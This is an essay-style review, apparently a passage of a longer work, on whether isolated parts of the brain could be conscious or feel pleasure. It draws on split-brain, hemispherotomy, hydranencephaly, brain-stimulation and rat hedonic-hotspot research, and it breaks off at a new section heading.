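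Human patients still have the optic crossing, but the right hemisphere receives the signals from whatever is to the left of where they are looking, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. In the classic experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, a patient who saw a picture flash on the left would say he had seen nothing, while his left hand picked out the matching object. The same thing happens with touch. In an example from UC Santa Barbara, a patient holding a comb in her left hand cannot say what it is, but runs it through her hair when asked to use it. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness.

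In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported results that fit this conclusion less well. They flashed shapes in different places to two split-brain patients. Aloud or with either hand, the patients could indicate that a shape had appeared on either side, and where, but they could not tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. In *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues describe similar findings from other laboratories. They suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify or name the object.

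Two streams of consciousness could also explain the results. Deep structures that both hemispheres share could carry simple information, such as where a flash occurred, and each hemisphere has some control over both arms. Lukas Volz and colleagues replied in 2018 that one hemisphere can also cue the other, for instance by starting a movement that the other notices. By exchanging information in these ways, the hemispheres could give the same answers without sharing a mind.

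Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) tested one patient further in *Visual integration across fixation*. When he compared shapes on opposite sides of his visual field in his usual way, he was guessing, yet he felt confident in his answers. He did better once he had to approach the task deliberately. Pinto and colleagues take this as evidence that automatic processing is split and conscious processing is not. But this is only one patient, and a deliberate strategy might work by passing information through the remaining connections. His confidence still shows that someone can fail to notice a division in his own perception.

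This weakens another argument for a single stream. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) points out that patients do not report a second personality, even when one hand reaches for clothes they don't want to wear. But if there were a second stream, the hemisphere that talks would have no access to it, and the hand cannot speak.

A small part of the corpus callosum can keep the hemispheres working together. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that a patient with only one centimetre left, at the back, still had widespread synchrony between the hemispheres, while complete cuts disrupted it. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested vision, touch, spatial ability and language, and found that a patient with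 only the rear fibres behaved as though his corpus callosum were intact.

Under integrated information theory's exclusion rule, one consciousness should become two once a surgeon has cut enough fibres between the hemispheres that each has more integrated information than the two together. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Christof Koch presents the patients with partial and complete cuts as evidence for this. However, the theory doesn't specify how many fibres would have to be cut in a real brain. Global workspace theory could also explain the findings, since a few remaining fibres might be enough for both hemispheres to share one workspace.

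Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) included a simple computer model in which cutting the connections between the hemispheres turned one integrated system into two. The cut left a third, much less integrated system, made up of both hemispheres and a shared source of input beneath them. This third system might account for the emotional arousal that the hemispheres seem to share. But the exclusion rule rules out a third consciousness, so anyone who accepts it needs a different explanation for the shared arousal.

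Gottlieb, writing for Rethink Priorities, examines the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's argument that split-brain patients contain two subjects. Schechter argues that each hemisphere supports experiences, but that the patient can't use both hemispheres' experiences together in speech, reasoning and action. She infers that the experiences don't belong to one perspective, and that there is one subject for each perspective. Gottlieb considers it highly contentious to infer that experiences are divided because the patient can't use them together, since someone might experience two things together without being able to report them together. He puts the probability that there is more than one subject at 0.1 at most.

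His doubt is mainly about how many subjects there are. It is harder to doubt that the mute hemisphere contributes to some experience, since it can recognise objects and guide a hand to use them properly. Less flexible behaviour is much weaker evidence of experience. Gottlieb describes experiments in which an amputated octopus arm moved away from a pinprick. People whose spinal cords are completely severed also pull back their legs from things that would hurt, although they feel nothing there, so the octopus arm could move away without any pain.

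### Looking at an isolated hemisphere's blood flow

A hemispherotomy disconnects one hemisphere even from the structures that a split-brain patient's hemispheres still share. Surgeons now prefer it to hemispherectomy because it causes fewer complications. The amount of brain they isolate varies. In one common technique, they remove the temporal lobe to reach the fibres they need to cut. The surgeons who treated Blauwblomme's two patients instead worked from the midline and left intact the long fibres within the hemisphere.

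Blauwblomme and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that usually follow changes in neural activity. Researchers call two areas functionally connected if their signals rise and fall together, even if no fibre runs directly between them. Eight patients agreed to take part, but six moved too much, were still having seizures in the isolated hemisphere, or couldn't complete the scans without sedation. The remaining two were a 17-year-old who had undergone surgery at 14 and a 4-year-old who had undergone surgery at 2.

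The isolated hemispheres had about 37% and 76% of normal blood flow. The signals in each boy's left and right hemispheres were almost uncorrelated (0.09 and 0.03, compared with typical values of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy people of their ages). Yet within each isolated hemisphere, signals were still correlated between areas that normally work together in vision, hearing, movement and attention.

Some of this could come from blood vessels rather than neurons, because the two hemispheres share a circulation. The younger boy's isolated hemisphere seemed connected to his cerebellum, but this connection disappeared when the researchers removed the signal of a large vein from the data. The connections within the hemisphere remained after the same correction.

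Blauwblomme and colleagues then used a computer program trained to distinguish 26 minimally conscious patients from 19 in a vegetative state. It gave the older boy's healthy hemisphere a 96% probability of being in the minimally conscious group, and his isolated hemisphere 65%. The researchers interpret the lower figure as a lower level of consciousness, but it still places the isolated hemisphere in the minimally conscious group more likely than not. The program had no category for healthy people, so minimally conscious was the highest level it could assign, even to the healthy hemisphere of a teenager who spoke three languages. It was also trained on adults with severe brain injuries, and the researchers treat its result as only indicative.

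In a larger study, Bauer and colleagues invited everyone who had undergone a hemispherotomy at the University Hospital Bonn between 1992 and 2015, and analysed scans of 26 of them and 24 healthy volunteers. They were interested in the default-mode network, a group of areas near the middle and towards the sides of the cortex that is especially active when people remember, daydream or think about the future. Disease had damaged these areas in most of the disconnected hemispheres, so they could look for the network in only eight.

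In those eight, signals at the back and front of the network were still related, and the strength of the network's internal connections did not differ significantly from that in healthy people. But some areas outside the network normally become less active as the network becomes more active, and this opposition was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Bauer and colleagues say this suggests that the hemispheres, if they are conscious at all, have a lower level of consciousness than in ordinary waking life.

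With only eight hemispheres, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of no difference. The scans also blur together signals from neighbouring areas, and parts of the network lie near the midline, so some signal might have leaked across from the healthy side. But if much had leaked, the two hemispheres' signals should have been related, and Bauer and colleagues found no significant relation.

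Two patients also had scans before surgery. Each had a single network spread over both hemispheres, and a month after surgery each hemisphere had a separate network. By five months, one patient's isolated hemisphere had lost the connection to the front of the network. Two patients are too few to show whether this is common.

Bauer and colleagues regard activity in the default-mode network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Even its necessity is doubtful, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network in people who are having vivid experiences, as Colombo and colleagues point out.

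### Slow waves in waking children

Colombo and colleagues placed 19 electrodes on the scalps of ten children, including the girl whose left hemisphere had been isolated, to record electroencephalograms (EEGs), which track the brain's electrical activity from moment to moment. Surgeons isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers recorded each child in the year before surgery, at ages 2 to 11, and again between seven months and three years after it. All the children were awake, and the researchers used at least three minutes of each recording without signs of epilepsy.

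After surgery, waves slower than two per second became stronger on the isolated side in every child. Colombo and colleagues also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the strength of brain activity falls as its frequency rises. If P is the power at frequency f, then roughly

P = c × f^β,

where c is a constant and β is the exponent. If β is −1, activity at 10 cycles per second has a tenth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second. If β is −3, it has only a thousandth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates more. Because the exponent compares frequencies within one recording, it is less sensitive than the strength of the slow waves alone to how much cortex lies under the electrodes.

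The exponent became more negative on the isolated side in all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings of 44 healthy children who were awake or in non-REM sleep, the kind of sleep with slow waves. Non-REM sleep has three stages, from N1 (lightest) to N3 (deepest).

| | Exponent before surgery | Exponent after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex that surgeons isolated | Like N1 sleep | Between N2 and N3 sleep |
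| Matching cortex on the other side | Closest to wakefulness | Closest to wakefulness |

The healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections with the isolated one, but it did not slow significantly. This suggests that the isolated hemisphere slowed mainly because it had lost input from the thalamus and brainstem.

The isolated cortex resembled sleeping cortex, but its slow waves were smaller and lasted longer, and it lacked sleep spindles, short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. In ordinary deep sleep, slow waves occur because neurons repeatedly fall silent together, which interrupts the back-and-forth activity that many researchers think consciousness requires. If such silences also interrupt activity in the isolated hemisphere, they are a better reason to doubt that it is conscious than its resemblance to sleeping cortex.

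Sleepers sometimes have experiences. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from non-REM sleep described a dream 12% to 45% of the time and said they had experienced nothing 22% to 50% of the time. The rest of the time, they felt they had been dreaming but could not say about what. In a recent survey of the deepest stage of sleep, about 70% of reports were of no experience.

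We can't conclude that an isolated hemisphere has a 30% chance of dreaming. The slow waves that accompany dreams tend to be large, steep and followed by bursts of fast activity, and they seem to involve signals from the brainstem and thalamus. Small, shallow waves from local activity in the cortex are more common when people report nothing. The waves in the isolated hemispheres look more like these, which makes a dream less likely. But scalp recordings can miss local activity. During sleepwalking and similar states, electrodes inside the brain have found small areas that look awake while the scalp recording looks asleep. Colombo and colleagues mention only one case of isolated cortex recorded from inside the brain, in which part of a frontal lobe alternated between bursts of activity and silence, as the brain does in very deep anaesthesia.

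### Why the two kinds of measurement disagree

The fMRI studies found a network that people use when they daydream, and the EEG study found waves like those of deep sleep. Both findings could be correct because they involve different timescales. Bauer and colleagues analysed changes that cycle roughly every 12 to 110 seconds, while the waves Colombo and colleagues recorded last about a second. A hemisphere could fall silent every second and still have two areas whose average activity rises and falls together over half a minute.

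The default-mode network can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma. Bauer and colleagues cite studies in which connections within it break down during anaesthesia, but connections can weaken considerably without the overall pattern disappearing. Functional connectivity can even increase when activity falls, as it did when researchers suppressed activity in the prefrontal cortex of mice. This complicates attempts to infer consciousness from an fMRI scan.

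Split-brain patients provide another reason for caution. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, researchers report that some sensory and motor areas seemed to remain connected across the hemispheres after complete cuts, although the patients' behaviour showed disconnection. They investigated whether both hemispheres were receiving the same input at the same time. An isolated hemisphere has almost no sensory input, but it shares a pulse and a blood supply with the other hemisphere.

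I therefore think the EEG is better evidence about whether the isolated hemisphere is conscious now. The fMRI is mostly evidence that its connections have survived, which might allow consciousness to return if something else excited the cortex.

### What healthy cortex does when isolated

The cortex in these children was abnormal before surgery disconnected it. Some had malformations from birth, others had suffered strokes around birth, and the EEG was already slightly slow. These abnormalities can't explain why the EEG slowed much more after surgery in the same children, but perhaps healthy cortex would have slowed less.

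Experiments on animals count against this. Igor Timofeev and colleagues (2000) cut under and around slabs of cortex in cats, leaving the blood supply intact. Bayne and colleagues report that a slab 10 by 6 millimetres had a burst of activity only every 10 to 30 seconds or so. A slab 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of a fold on the surface of a human brain, had a continuous slow rhythm of about one wave per second. So healthy cortex also produces slow waves when isolated, and a larger piece is more active than a smaller one.

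A human hemisphere still has slow waves years after surgery, even though it is far larger than either slab. To wake up, it seems to need a certain kind of input rather than more cortex.

### Measuring complexity instead of asking

Bayne and colleagues suggest testing an isolated brain or hemisphere with the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which requires neither senses nor movement. Researchers have used this magnetic-pulse measure during ketamine anaesthesia. A computer turns the cortex's electrical response to the pulse into a table of ones and zeros showing where and when activity was above its usual level. It then compresses the table as it would a file and corrects for the number of ones.

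If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the table repeats itself and a short description is enough. The same is true if the response stays in one place and soon fades. The score is high only if the pulse affects many areas in different ways. Random noise would also be hard to compress, so researchers count only activity that the pulse reliably causes.

In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues chose a threshold by testing 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. Some had dreamed or taken ketamine, and others reported no experience after deep sleep or anaesthesia. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. Among patients whose behaviour showed minimal consciousness, 95% scored above it. Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state also scored above it, and may have been conscious without being able to show it.

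In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen doubt that such a measure can tell us about a system that never reports anything. Slices of cortex stimulated in a dish scored about 0.2 on a version of the PCI. A person with that score would probably be unconscious, but Cecconi and colleagues ask whether the slices are too. They compare the index to a thermometer, since 40°C is a fever in a resting woman but normal for many birds. We can correct for this because we know independently what a healthy bird is like, but we have no independent way to identify a conscious slice.

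They also argue that high complexity may be necessary for experience but not sufficient. For instance, an experience might have to belong to a first-person point of view, which a complex network could lack.

In a reply, Bayne and colleagues agree that scores from slices and people are not comparable, partly because the two techniques work at different scales. They deny that using complexity as a sign of consciousness means defining consciousness as complexity, just as using crying as a sign of pain doesn't mean defining pain as crying. They note that we judge whether animals are conscious by signs we first checked in people, so a general ban on extending such signs to new cases would rule out those judgments too. They also argue that complexity could help explain why an experience is both unified and rich, which gives us some reason to trust it as a sign in a new case.

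The objection is much stronger against the slice than against the girl's isolated hemisphere, because her hemisphere is human cortex in its usual place. Researchers can measure it with the same electrodes they use on the healthy hemisphere beside it, and can compare it with its own state before surgery.

But none of the reports of experience came from an isolated hemisphere, and half a brain may not behave like a small whole one. In 2021, Sebastian Halder and colleagues analysed EEG recordings from seven patients during the Wada test. Measures of the variety in the signals did not significantly distinguish the anaesthetised hemispheres from the awake ones across the group, although four patients showed a clear drop on the anaesthetised side. These measures did not use a magnetic pulse, so the PCI might have done better. The two hemispheres could also still exchange signals, a complication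 that hemispherotomy removes.

Colombo and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues recommend measuring the PCI of isolated hemispheres, though Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulating epilepsy-prone tissue is risky. A low score would be consistent with the slow waves and strengthen the case that the hemisphere feels nothing. A high score would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the hemisphere is conscious or that cortex without a thalamus and brainstem can be complex and still unconscious.

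### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, most or all of both cerebral hemispheres is missing at birth, and fluid fills the space. The usual cause is thought to be a failure of the blood supply before birth. The brainstem is largely intact, and parts of the thalamus may be too. Many children with the condition die in infancy, but with good care some live for years. If experience depends on the cortex, these children should experience little or nothing.

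The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that children with little or no cortex are conscious. He had read thousands of messages from parents and carers and spent a week with five families whose children were between ten months and five years old. Besides being awake, the children smiled and laughed when someone played with them, fussed or arched their backs when upset, and seemed to prefer particular people, toys and tunes. Alan Shewmon and colleagues had described similar behaviour in 1999 in four older children who also had little or no cortex.

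Merker bases his argument on how animals choose their movements as well as on the children. An animal can make only one main movement at a time, so it has to combine information about its surroundings, its needs and its possible next actions. He thinks structures in and around the upper brainstem combine these into a single, constantly changing model of the animal in its surroundings, and that this is a basic form of consciousness. The cortex supplies much of the detail. In support, he cites rats that lost their cortex soon after birth but could still play, mate and raise young. He also cites the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who removed large areas of cortex from awake patients without making them unconscious.

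One reply is that most of these children have some cortex left, often at the back of the brain. Merker answers that their abilities don't match the cortex that remains. They usually hear better than they see, although visual areas are more likely to survive than auditory ones. This makes it less plausible that the remaining cortex explains their abilities, but doesn't rule it out, because a developing brain can use its tissue in unusual ways.

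Critics also doubt that the behaviour requires experience. Some people who lose the main visual area of the cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to a light there more accurately than chance. This is called blindsight, and the midbrain probably contributes to it. If the midbrain can guide a hand without visual experience the person can report, it might also produce a smile without joy. Gottlieb notes that patients in a vegetative state can yell and make pained faces. This is weaker evidence because, according to Bayne and colleagues, about 15% of unresponsive patients can change their brain activity on request and so may be conscious.

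Merker could reply that a person with blindsight uses her cortex to answer the question, so her answer shows only that her cortex has no access to what her midbrain is doing. Most of us would also find it much harder to doubt that experience lies behind the laughter of a child who knows her mother than behind the pointing of a finger. But we are built to respond to a child's face this way whether or not experience lies behind it.

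When lack of oxygen destroys most of an adult's cortex but spares the brainstem, the patient usually wakes into a vegetative state and shows none of the social behaviour that Merker describes in the children. This is also a difficulty for Merker, since we might expect more from these adults if the upper brainstem were enough for consciousness. Merker can reply that their brainstems had always worked with a cortex and may also have been damaged, whereas the children's had developed without a cortex. That is reasonable, but it makes the children a poor guide to what an ordinary brainstem could feel if the rest of the brain were removed.

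I think the children's behaviour is good enough evidence to justify giving them pain relief and company. It also weakens the assumption that experience must involve the cortex. But it isn't evidence that a small isolated circuit could feel anything, since each child's brainstem keeps a body alive, receives signals from the ears and skin, and moves the face. Even if only whole living creatures have experiences, these children would qualify.

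## Local brain activity and single feelings, including pleasure

Unlike surgery and injury, which remove brain tissue, electrical stimulation changes the activity at one spot, and an awake patient can say at once what it felt like. If the current makes someone see a flash or feel pleased, this doesn't show that the tissue there could produce the experience by itself, because the rest of the brain is still intact.

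### What a current in the cortex produces

Before operating on severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes place a hundred or more electrodes on a patient's brain to find where the seizures start. Doctors also pass a current between pairs of electrodes to learn what the tissue does before surgeons remove any of it. *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reports results from 67 patients whom the neurologist Josef Parvizi tested this way at Stanford. After each burst of current, Parvizi asked an open question such as "Any change?" If the patient noticed nothing, Parvizi raised the current until something happened or he reached the safe limit.

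Electrical current produced an effect at only 37% of the 1,537 sites. The rate was 55% in areas for movement and touch, 52% in visual areas, and 21% in the default-mode network, which people use when they daydream. At the very front of the brain, patients could detect almost no effect.

Stimulating the visual areas mostly produced simple visual effects, such as a blue and silver star that one patient saw. Effects elsewhere were rarer but more varied, and included memories, fear and pleasure. One patient said, "That felt good; quite erotic." Parvizi also pretended to stimulate 116 times, and patients reported an effect only 11 times, so they were probably not imagining most of what they described.

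The silent sites received more current on average than the responsive ones needed, so too little current doesn't explain their silence. Fox and colleagues suggest that areas with many long connections quickly disperse the current. Neurons there also tend to respond to complicated combinations of things, so crude stimulation may not produce any recognisable pattern. Patients may also have mistaken some effects for their own passing thoughts. A silent area could therefore still contribute to experience, but extra activity in just any piece of cortex evidently isn't enough to produce a feeling that someone notices.

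A responsive site isn't a self-contained source of experience either, because the current directly affects about half a million cells, whose signals then travel to other areas. *Targeting intracranial electrical stimulation to network regions defined within individuals*, a more recent study, mapped each patient's networks with fMRI and found that stimulating one site had effects across a network. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of mapping to the insula, a deeply folded area that the 2020 study left out.

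### A consciousness for each quality

The neurobiologist Semir Zeki thinks some local areas produce experiences of their own. Area V4, on the underside of the brain, is especially important for seeing colour, and another, V5, towards the side, for seeing motion. Zeki proposes that activity in V4 produces a "microconsciousness" of colour and activity in V5 produces one of motion, and that the brain then binds these into an experience of, say, a red bus going past. Being aware of yourself as the person who sees the bus is a further stage.

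His main evidence is that people can lose one quality and keep the others. After damage around V4, some patients see the world in shades of grey but still recognise shapes and see things move. A patient known as L.M., whom Josef Zihl and colleagues described in 1983, had trouble seeing movement after damage to both sides of her brain that included V5, but she could still see colour and shape. When she poured tea, it looked frozen in the air, and she couldn't see the level rising in the cup. A car that had seemed far away was suddenly close.

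Zeki also cites a man known as G.Y., who lost the main visual area on one side of his brain as a child. He was blind to most things in half of his visual field, but said he was aware of fast movements there, and scans showed activity in V5. If he was right about his own experience, V5 can contribute to an experience of motion without its usual input from the main visual area.

In 1997 Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki added evidence about timing. They showed people patterns that kept changing colour and direction, and asked which colour went with which direction. People's mistakes suggested that they perceived a change of colour about 70 to 80 milliseconds before a simultaneous change of direction. Zeki infers that each area completes its own experience without waiting for the other. The delay could instead arise when the brain compares the two changes.

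The patients' losses show that V4 is necessary for normal colour vision, but not that it is sufficient. L.M. and G.Y. each had a working brainstem, a thalamus and most of their cortex, so their cases don't show that an isolated area can produce experience. G.K. denied seeing a face that activated his face area, which is a further difficulty for Zeki unless the activity was too weak or G.K. had an experience that he couldn't report.

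Recurrent processing theory also allows experience to arise in sensory cortex, but the feedback it requires usually runs between several areas. Zeki's hypothesis implies that smaller units have experiences while they are embedded in the brain. It does not settle whether V4 would experience colour in a dish, and no patient has lost all of the brain except V4.

### Building blocks or a unified field

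John Searle's review *Consciousness* (2000) describes two ways of thinking about local brain areas. One is the building-block view, in which each local process makes its own conscious state, such as an experience of red, and these states combine into a whole experience. If so, researchers could explain consciousness by finding out how the brain makes one block. Zeki's hypothesis is a clear example of this view.

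Searle preferred the unified-field view, which holds that a creature must first be conscious as a whole and that local processes only modify that consciousness. He asked us to imagine waking from dreamless sleep in a dark and silent room. You are conscious, although you perceive almost nothing. When someone turns on the light, your visual system changes an experience that was already there. Searle expected this background consciousness to depend on a large part of the cortex and thalamus working together.

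The two views disagree about someone who is completely unconscious. Suppose a surgeon produces exactly the activity in her V4 that normally goes with seeing red, and nothing else in her brain changes. On the building-block view, there should be a flash of red and no other experience. Searle thought this possible but unlikely. In *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures* (2007), Tim Bayne also favoured the unified-field view, and recommended studying what makes a whole creature conscious rather than looking for the basis of one experience at a time.

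Stimulation in an awake person can't show which view is right. The patient who saw a star was already conscious of a hospital room. The current may have made a new block or changed her visual field, but she would have said the same thing either way. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the face area of a man's brain while he was looking at Parvizi, and he said Parvizi's face had turned into somebody else's. That sounds more like a change to an existing experience, but a supporter of the building-block view can say the current altered the block for the face.

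A better test would be to stimulate someone in dreamless sleep, wake her and ask what she had experienced. In 2005 Marcello Massimini and colleagues found that a magnetic pulse to the cortex during deep sleep has a mostly local effect, whereas in a waking brain it sets off activity in distant areas. If sleepers regularly reported a flash of colour and nothing else after a local response in V4, that would support the building-block view, provided the pulse hadn't partly woken them. If they reported nothing, that would give some support to the unified-field view, though they might have seen a flash and formed no memory of it.

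If each block needs background activity in the brainstem and thalamus, the building-block view also becomes less useful to someone who wants small conscious systems. A block of pleasure would then need the same support as a block of red. The unified-field view doesn't by itself require a whole human brain, because nobody knows how simple the field could be. A very simple creature, or a machine, might have a field containing little except pleasure.

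### Pressing the button

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and found that the rats would press a lever to switch on the current, some more than 1,000 times an hour. Many people concluded that the electrodes were in a pleasure centre.

At about the same time, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients, some of whom could later press a button to stimulate themselves. The best-known was a 24-year-old man called B-19. Heath was trying to cure him of depression and of homosexuality, which Heath considered a disorder. B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when Heath ended the session. Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

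In "New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain" (*Scientific American*), the neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge doubt that the current from B-19's electrodes gave him pleasure. They say they have never found evidence that any patient with such electrodes found the current pleasant, and B-19 never exclaimed that it felt nice. The current gave him an urge for sex and for more stimulation. He may have kept pressing the button because each press renewed the urge, much as someone can keep scratching a mosquito bite without enjoying it.

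Their claim about the patients seems too strong. In 1963 Heath described a man with narcolepsy who said that one of his buttons felt "good", as though he were building up to an orgasm. The man said he pressed it so often, sometimes frantically, because he was trying to reach the orgasm, but he never did. He seems to have felt both pleasure and an urge, and we can't tell how much of each from how often he pressed. Heath's patients also depended on him for their care and may have wanted to please him.

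Other reports are more convincing. Fox and colleagues used sham stimulation to check for wishful answers, and their patient volunteered that the current felt good. Kringelbach and Berridge themselves mention an amputee in whom brainstem stimulation relieved pain and produced deep feelings of pleasure. Scans during the stimulation showed more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Stimulating one spot can therefore probably make a person feel pleasure, but in the amputee a distant part of the cortex also became more active.

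### Liking and wanting

Berridge distinguishes "liking", the immediate positive reaction to something pleasant, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. He uses quotation marks because he thinks both can occur without the person being aware of them.

Rats can't rate their pleasure, so researchers watch their facial reactions to tastes. Smith, Mahler and colleagues explain in *Hedonic Hotspots* that newborn babies, apes, monkeys and rats stick out their tongues rhythmically at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Researchers run a sugar solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, film it from below and count the tongue movements and paw licks. Because the solution goes straight into the mouth, the rat's eagerness to reach food doesn't affect the count.

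A rat's facial reaction to a taste depends on whether the taste is good for the animal at the moment, not simply on whether it is sweet. Rats normally gape at a solution three times as salty as seawater, but if researchers use hormones to make them short of salt, the same solution makes them lick their lips.

Changing the level of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other, can change how much an animal "wants" a reward without changing how much it "likes" it. Mice with unusually high dopamine run faster towards something sweet, but lick their lips no more often than other mice. Rats with almost no dopamine will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they still lick their lips when sugar reaches their mouths. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, conclude that dopamine makes rewards attractive but not pleasant. In other rats, electrodes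 that raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain, made them eat more while they shook their heads and wiped their mouths as if the food were disgusting. A device that copied this circuit could produce a powerful urge without pleasure.

### Hotspots the size of a pinhead

Berridge's laboratory looked for places in the rat brain where a drug could increase "liking". The researchers injected a tiny drop of a drug that acts like the brain's own opioids, then gave the rat sugar. To see how far the drug's effect had spread, they stained the brain for Fos, a protein that many neurons make when they become active.

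In most of the accumbens, the drug made rats eat more but did not make sugar seem nicer. Smith and colleagues report that in one region of about a cubic millimetre, it also increased "liking" reactions up to fourfold. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports a threefold increase, and a two- to eightfold rise in food intake throughout the part of the accumbens that contains this region. If the region's volume is proportional to brain size, it would be a little under a cubic centimetre in a person.

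Researchers call such a place a hedonic hotspot. Smith and Berridge (2005), in *The Ventral Pallidum and Hedonic Reward*, mapped the effects of the same drug in the ventral pallidum, which lies just behind the accumbens and receives many of its signals. The hotspot there is about 0.8 cubic millimetres, and the drug roughly doubled "liking" reactions. Other hotspots are in the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the brainstem. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another in the olfactory tubercle, which lies below the accumbens and receives signals about smell. Three drugs there raised "liking" reactions to between 173% and 198% of their usual number.

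But a hotspot amplifies a reaction to something else. After Murata and Berridge injected the drugs, the rats showed no "liking" reactions until sugar entered their mouths. The drugs might have produced pleasure that did not show in the rats' faces, but the experiment gives no evidence of this.

Even amplifying "liking" needs more than one hotspot. In *Opioid Limbic Circuit for Reward*, Smith and Berridge (2007) found that stimulating the hotspot in either the accumbens or the pallidum with a drug did not raise "liking" when they blocked opioid signals in the other. Rats with a stimulated accumbens still ate more despite the block, so it had not simply made the drug ineffective. Stimulating either hotspot also changed activity in the other. The two seem to work as one circuit, at least when they make sugar more pleasant than usual.

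Murata and Berridge present their newer hotspot as part of the same network because stimulating it seemed to raise Fos in the pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex. That evidence is weaker because they compared only six treated rats with six untreated ones across 22 brain regions, and neither increase was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

A hotspot that can increase pleasure may not be necessary for ordinary pleasure. Rats usually go on "liking" sugar after damage to one part of the circuit. The exception is the ventral pallidum, where damage that includes the hotspot makes rats gape at sugar as though it were bitter. One man with damage in the same area after a drug overdose became depressed and said he no longer enjoyed alcohol. But nobody knows exactly which cells he lost, he gained weight over the following year, and people can become depressed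 after an overdose for many reasons.

Some evidence from people also suggests that opioids affect felt pleasure and not only facial reactions. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid signals. The volunteers got less pleasure from erotic pictures, and several brain areas, including the region around the accumbens, responded less to them. However, naloxone acts throughout the brain, so this doesn't show which areas the pleasure depended on.

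### Liking reactions without a forebrain

If "liking" reactions were a sure sign of felt pleasure, pleasure would need very little of the brain. In the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren decerebrated rats, disconnecting everything above the midbrain. With only a brainstem in control, the rats still licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine. Smith and colleagues mention similar reactions in babies born without a forebrain.

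Rats with more of their brains intact do not always react more normally:

| What remains of the brain | Reaction to sweet | Reaction to bitter |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Liking | Disgust |
| Brainstem, thalamus and hypothalamus | Disgust | Disgust |
| Everything except the cortex | Liking | Disgust |

The thalamus and hypothalamus seem to bias the brainstem towards disgust unless higher structures, probably including the ventral pallidum, counteract them. So the brainstem reacts positively to sugar by itself but stops doing so when it is part of a slightly larger system. The argument for conscious subsystems assumes that a part does the same thing alone as it does inside a whole, and this finding counts against that assumption. Even if a decerebrate rat felt pleasure, we couldn't infer that a brainstem inside a whole brain has a pleasure of its own.

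It is doubtful that decerebrate rats feel anything. Grill and Norgren found that these rats accepted less sugar when they were full, as normal rats do, but did not learn to reject a taste that had been followed by illness. Their reactions are therefore less responsive to what is good for them than a normal rat's are. The brainstem might produce facial expressions of pleasure without any pleasure being felt, just as a spinal cord severed from the brain can make a leg pull back without any pain.

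Merker would disagree, because a decerebrate rat still has the midbrain, where he locates much of the basis of consciousness. But these rats lack much of the behaviour he cites as evidence of consciousness in children with little or no cortex.

### When a liking reaction is felt

Berridge (2003), in *Pleasures of the brain*, distinguishes a core "liking" process, which causes the facial "liking" reaction, from a conscious feeling of pleasure. The core process normally helps to cause the feeling, but only when further brain systems become involved. By itself it can remain unconscious, so the reaction may occur without the pleasure being felt.

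Berridge's evidence comes partly from experiments with faces that appear too briefly for people to notice. After a hidden happy face, people drank more of a fruit drink and rated it more highly than after a hidden angry one. Yet they reported no change in how they felt when the faces appeared. Berridge infers that they had an emotional reaction without a feeling, but they may have had a slight feeling that they didn't notice or soon forgot. The effect on drinking could also reflect a change in "wanting", so the experiments are only indirect evidence of unconscious "liking".

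Many people think an unconscious pleasure is a contradiction. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, for instance, defined emotional systems as ones that can produce feelings, in animals as well as people. This dispute is partly about what to call pleasure, which depends on one's philosophical theory of it. But whatever we call the core process, we still have to find out whether a rat, or a piece of a rat, consciously experiences it.

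Kringelbach and Berridge think the orbitofrontal cortex may help make pleasure conscious. Activity in one part of it tracks how pleasant people find chocolate milk, and falls once they have had enough. That part could help produce the feeling, or only keep track of it to guide choices. Smith and colleagues warn more generally that brain activity that varies with pleasure may neither cause it nor be necessary for it. Rats without any cortex react normally to sugar, so the cortex isn't needed for the reaction, but rats can't report whether they enjoy the sugar.

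### The smallest circuit for felt pleasure

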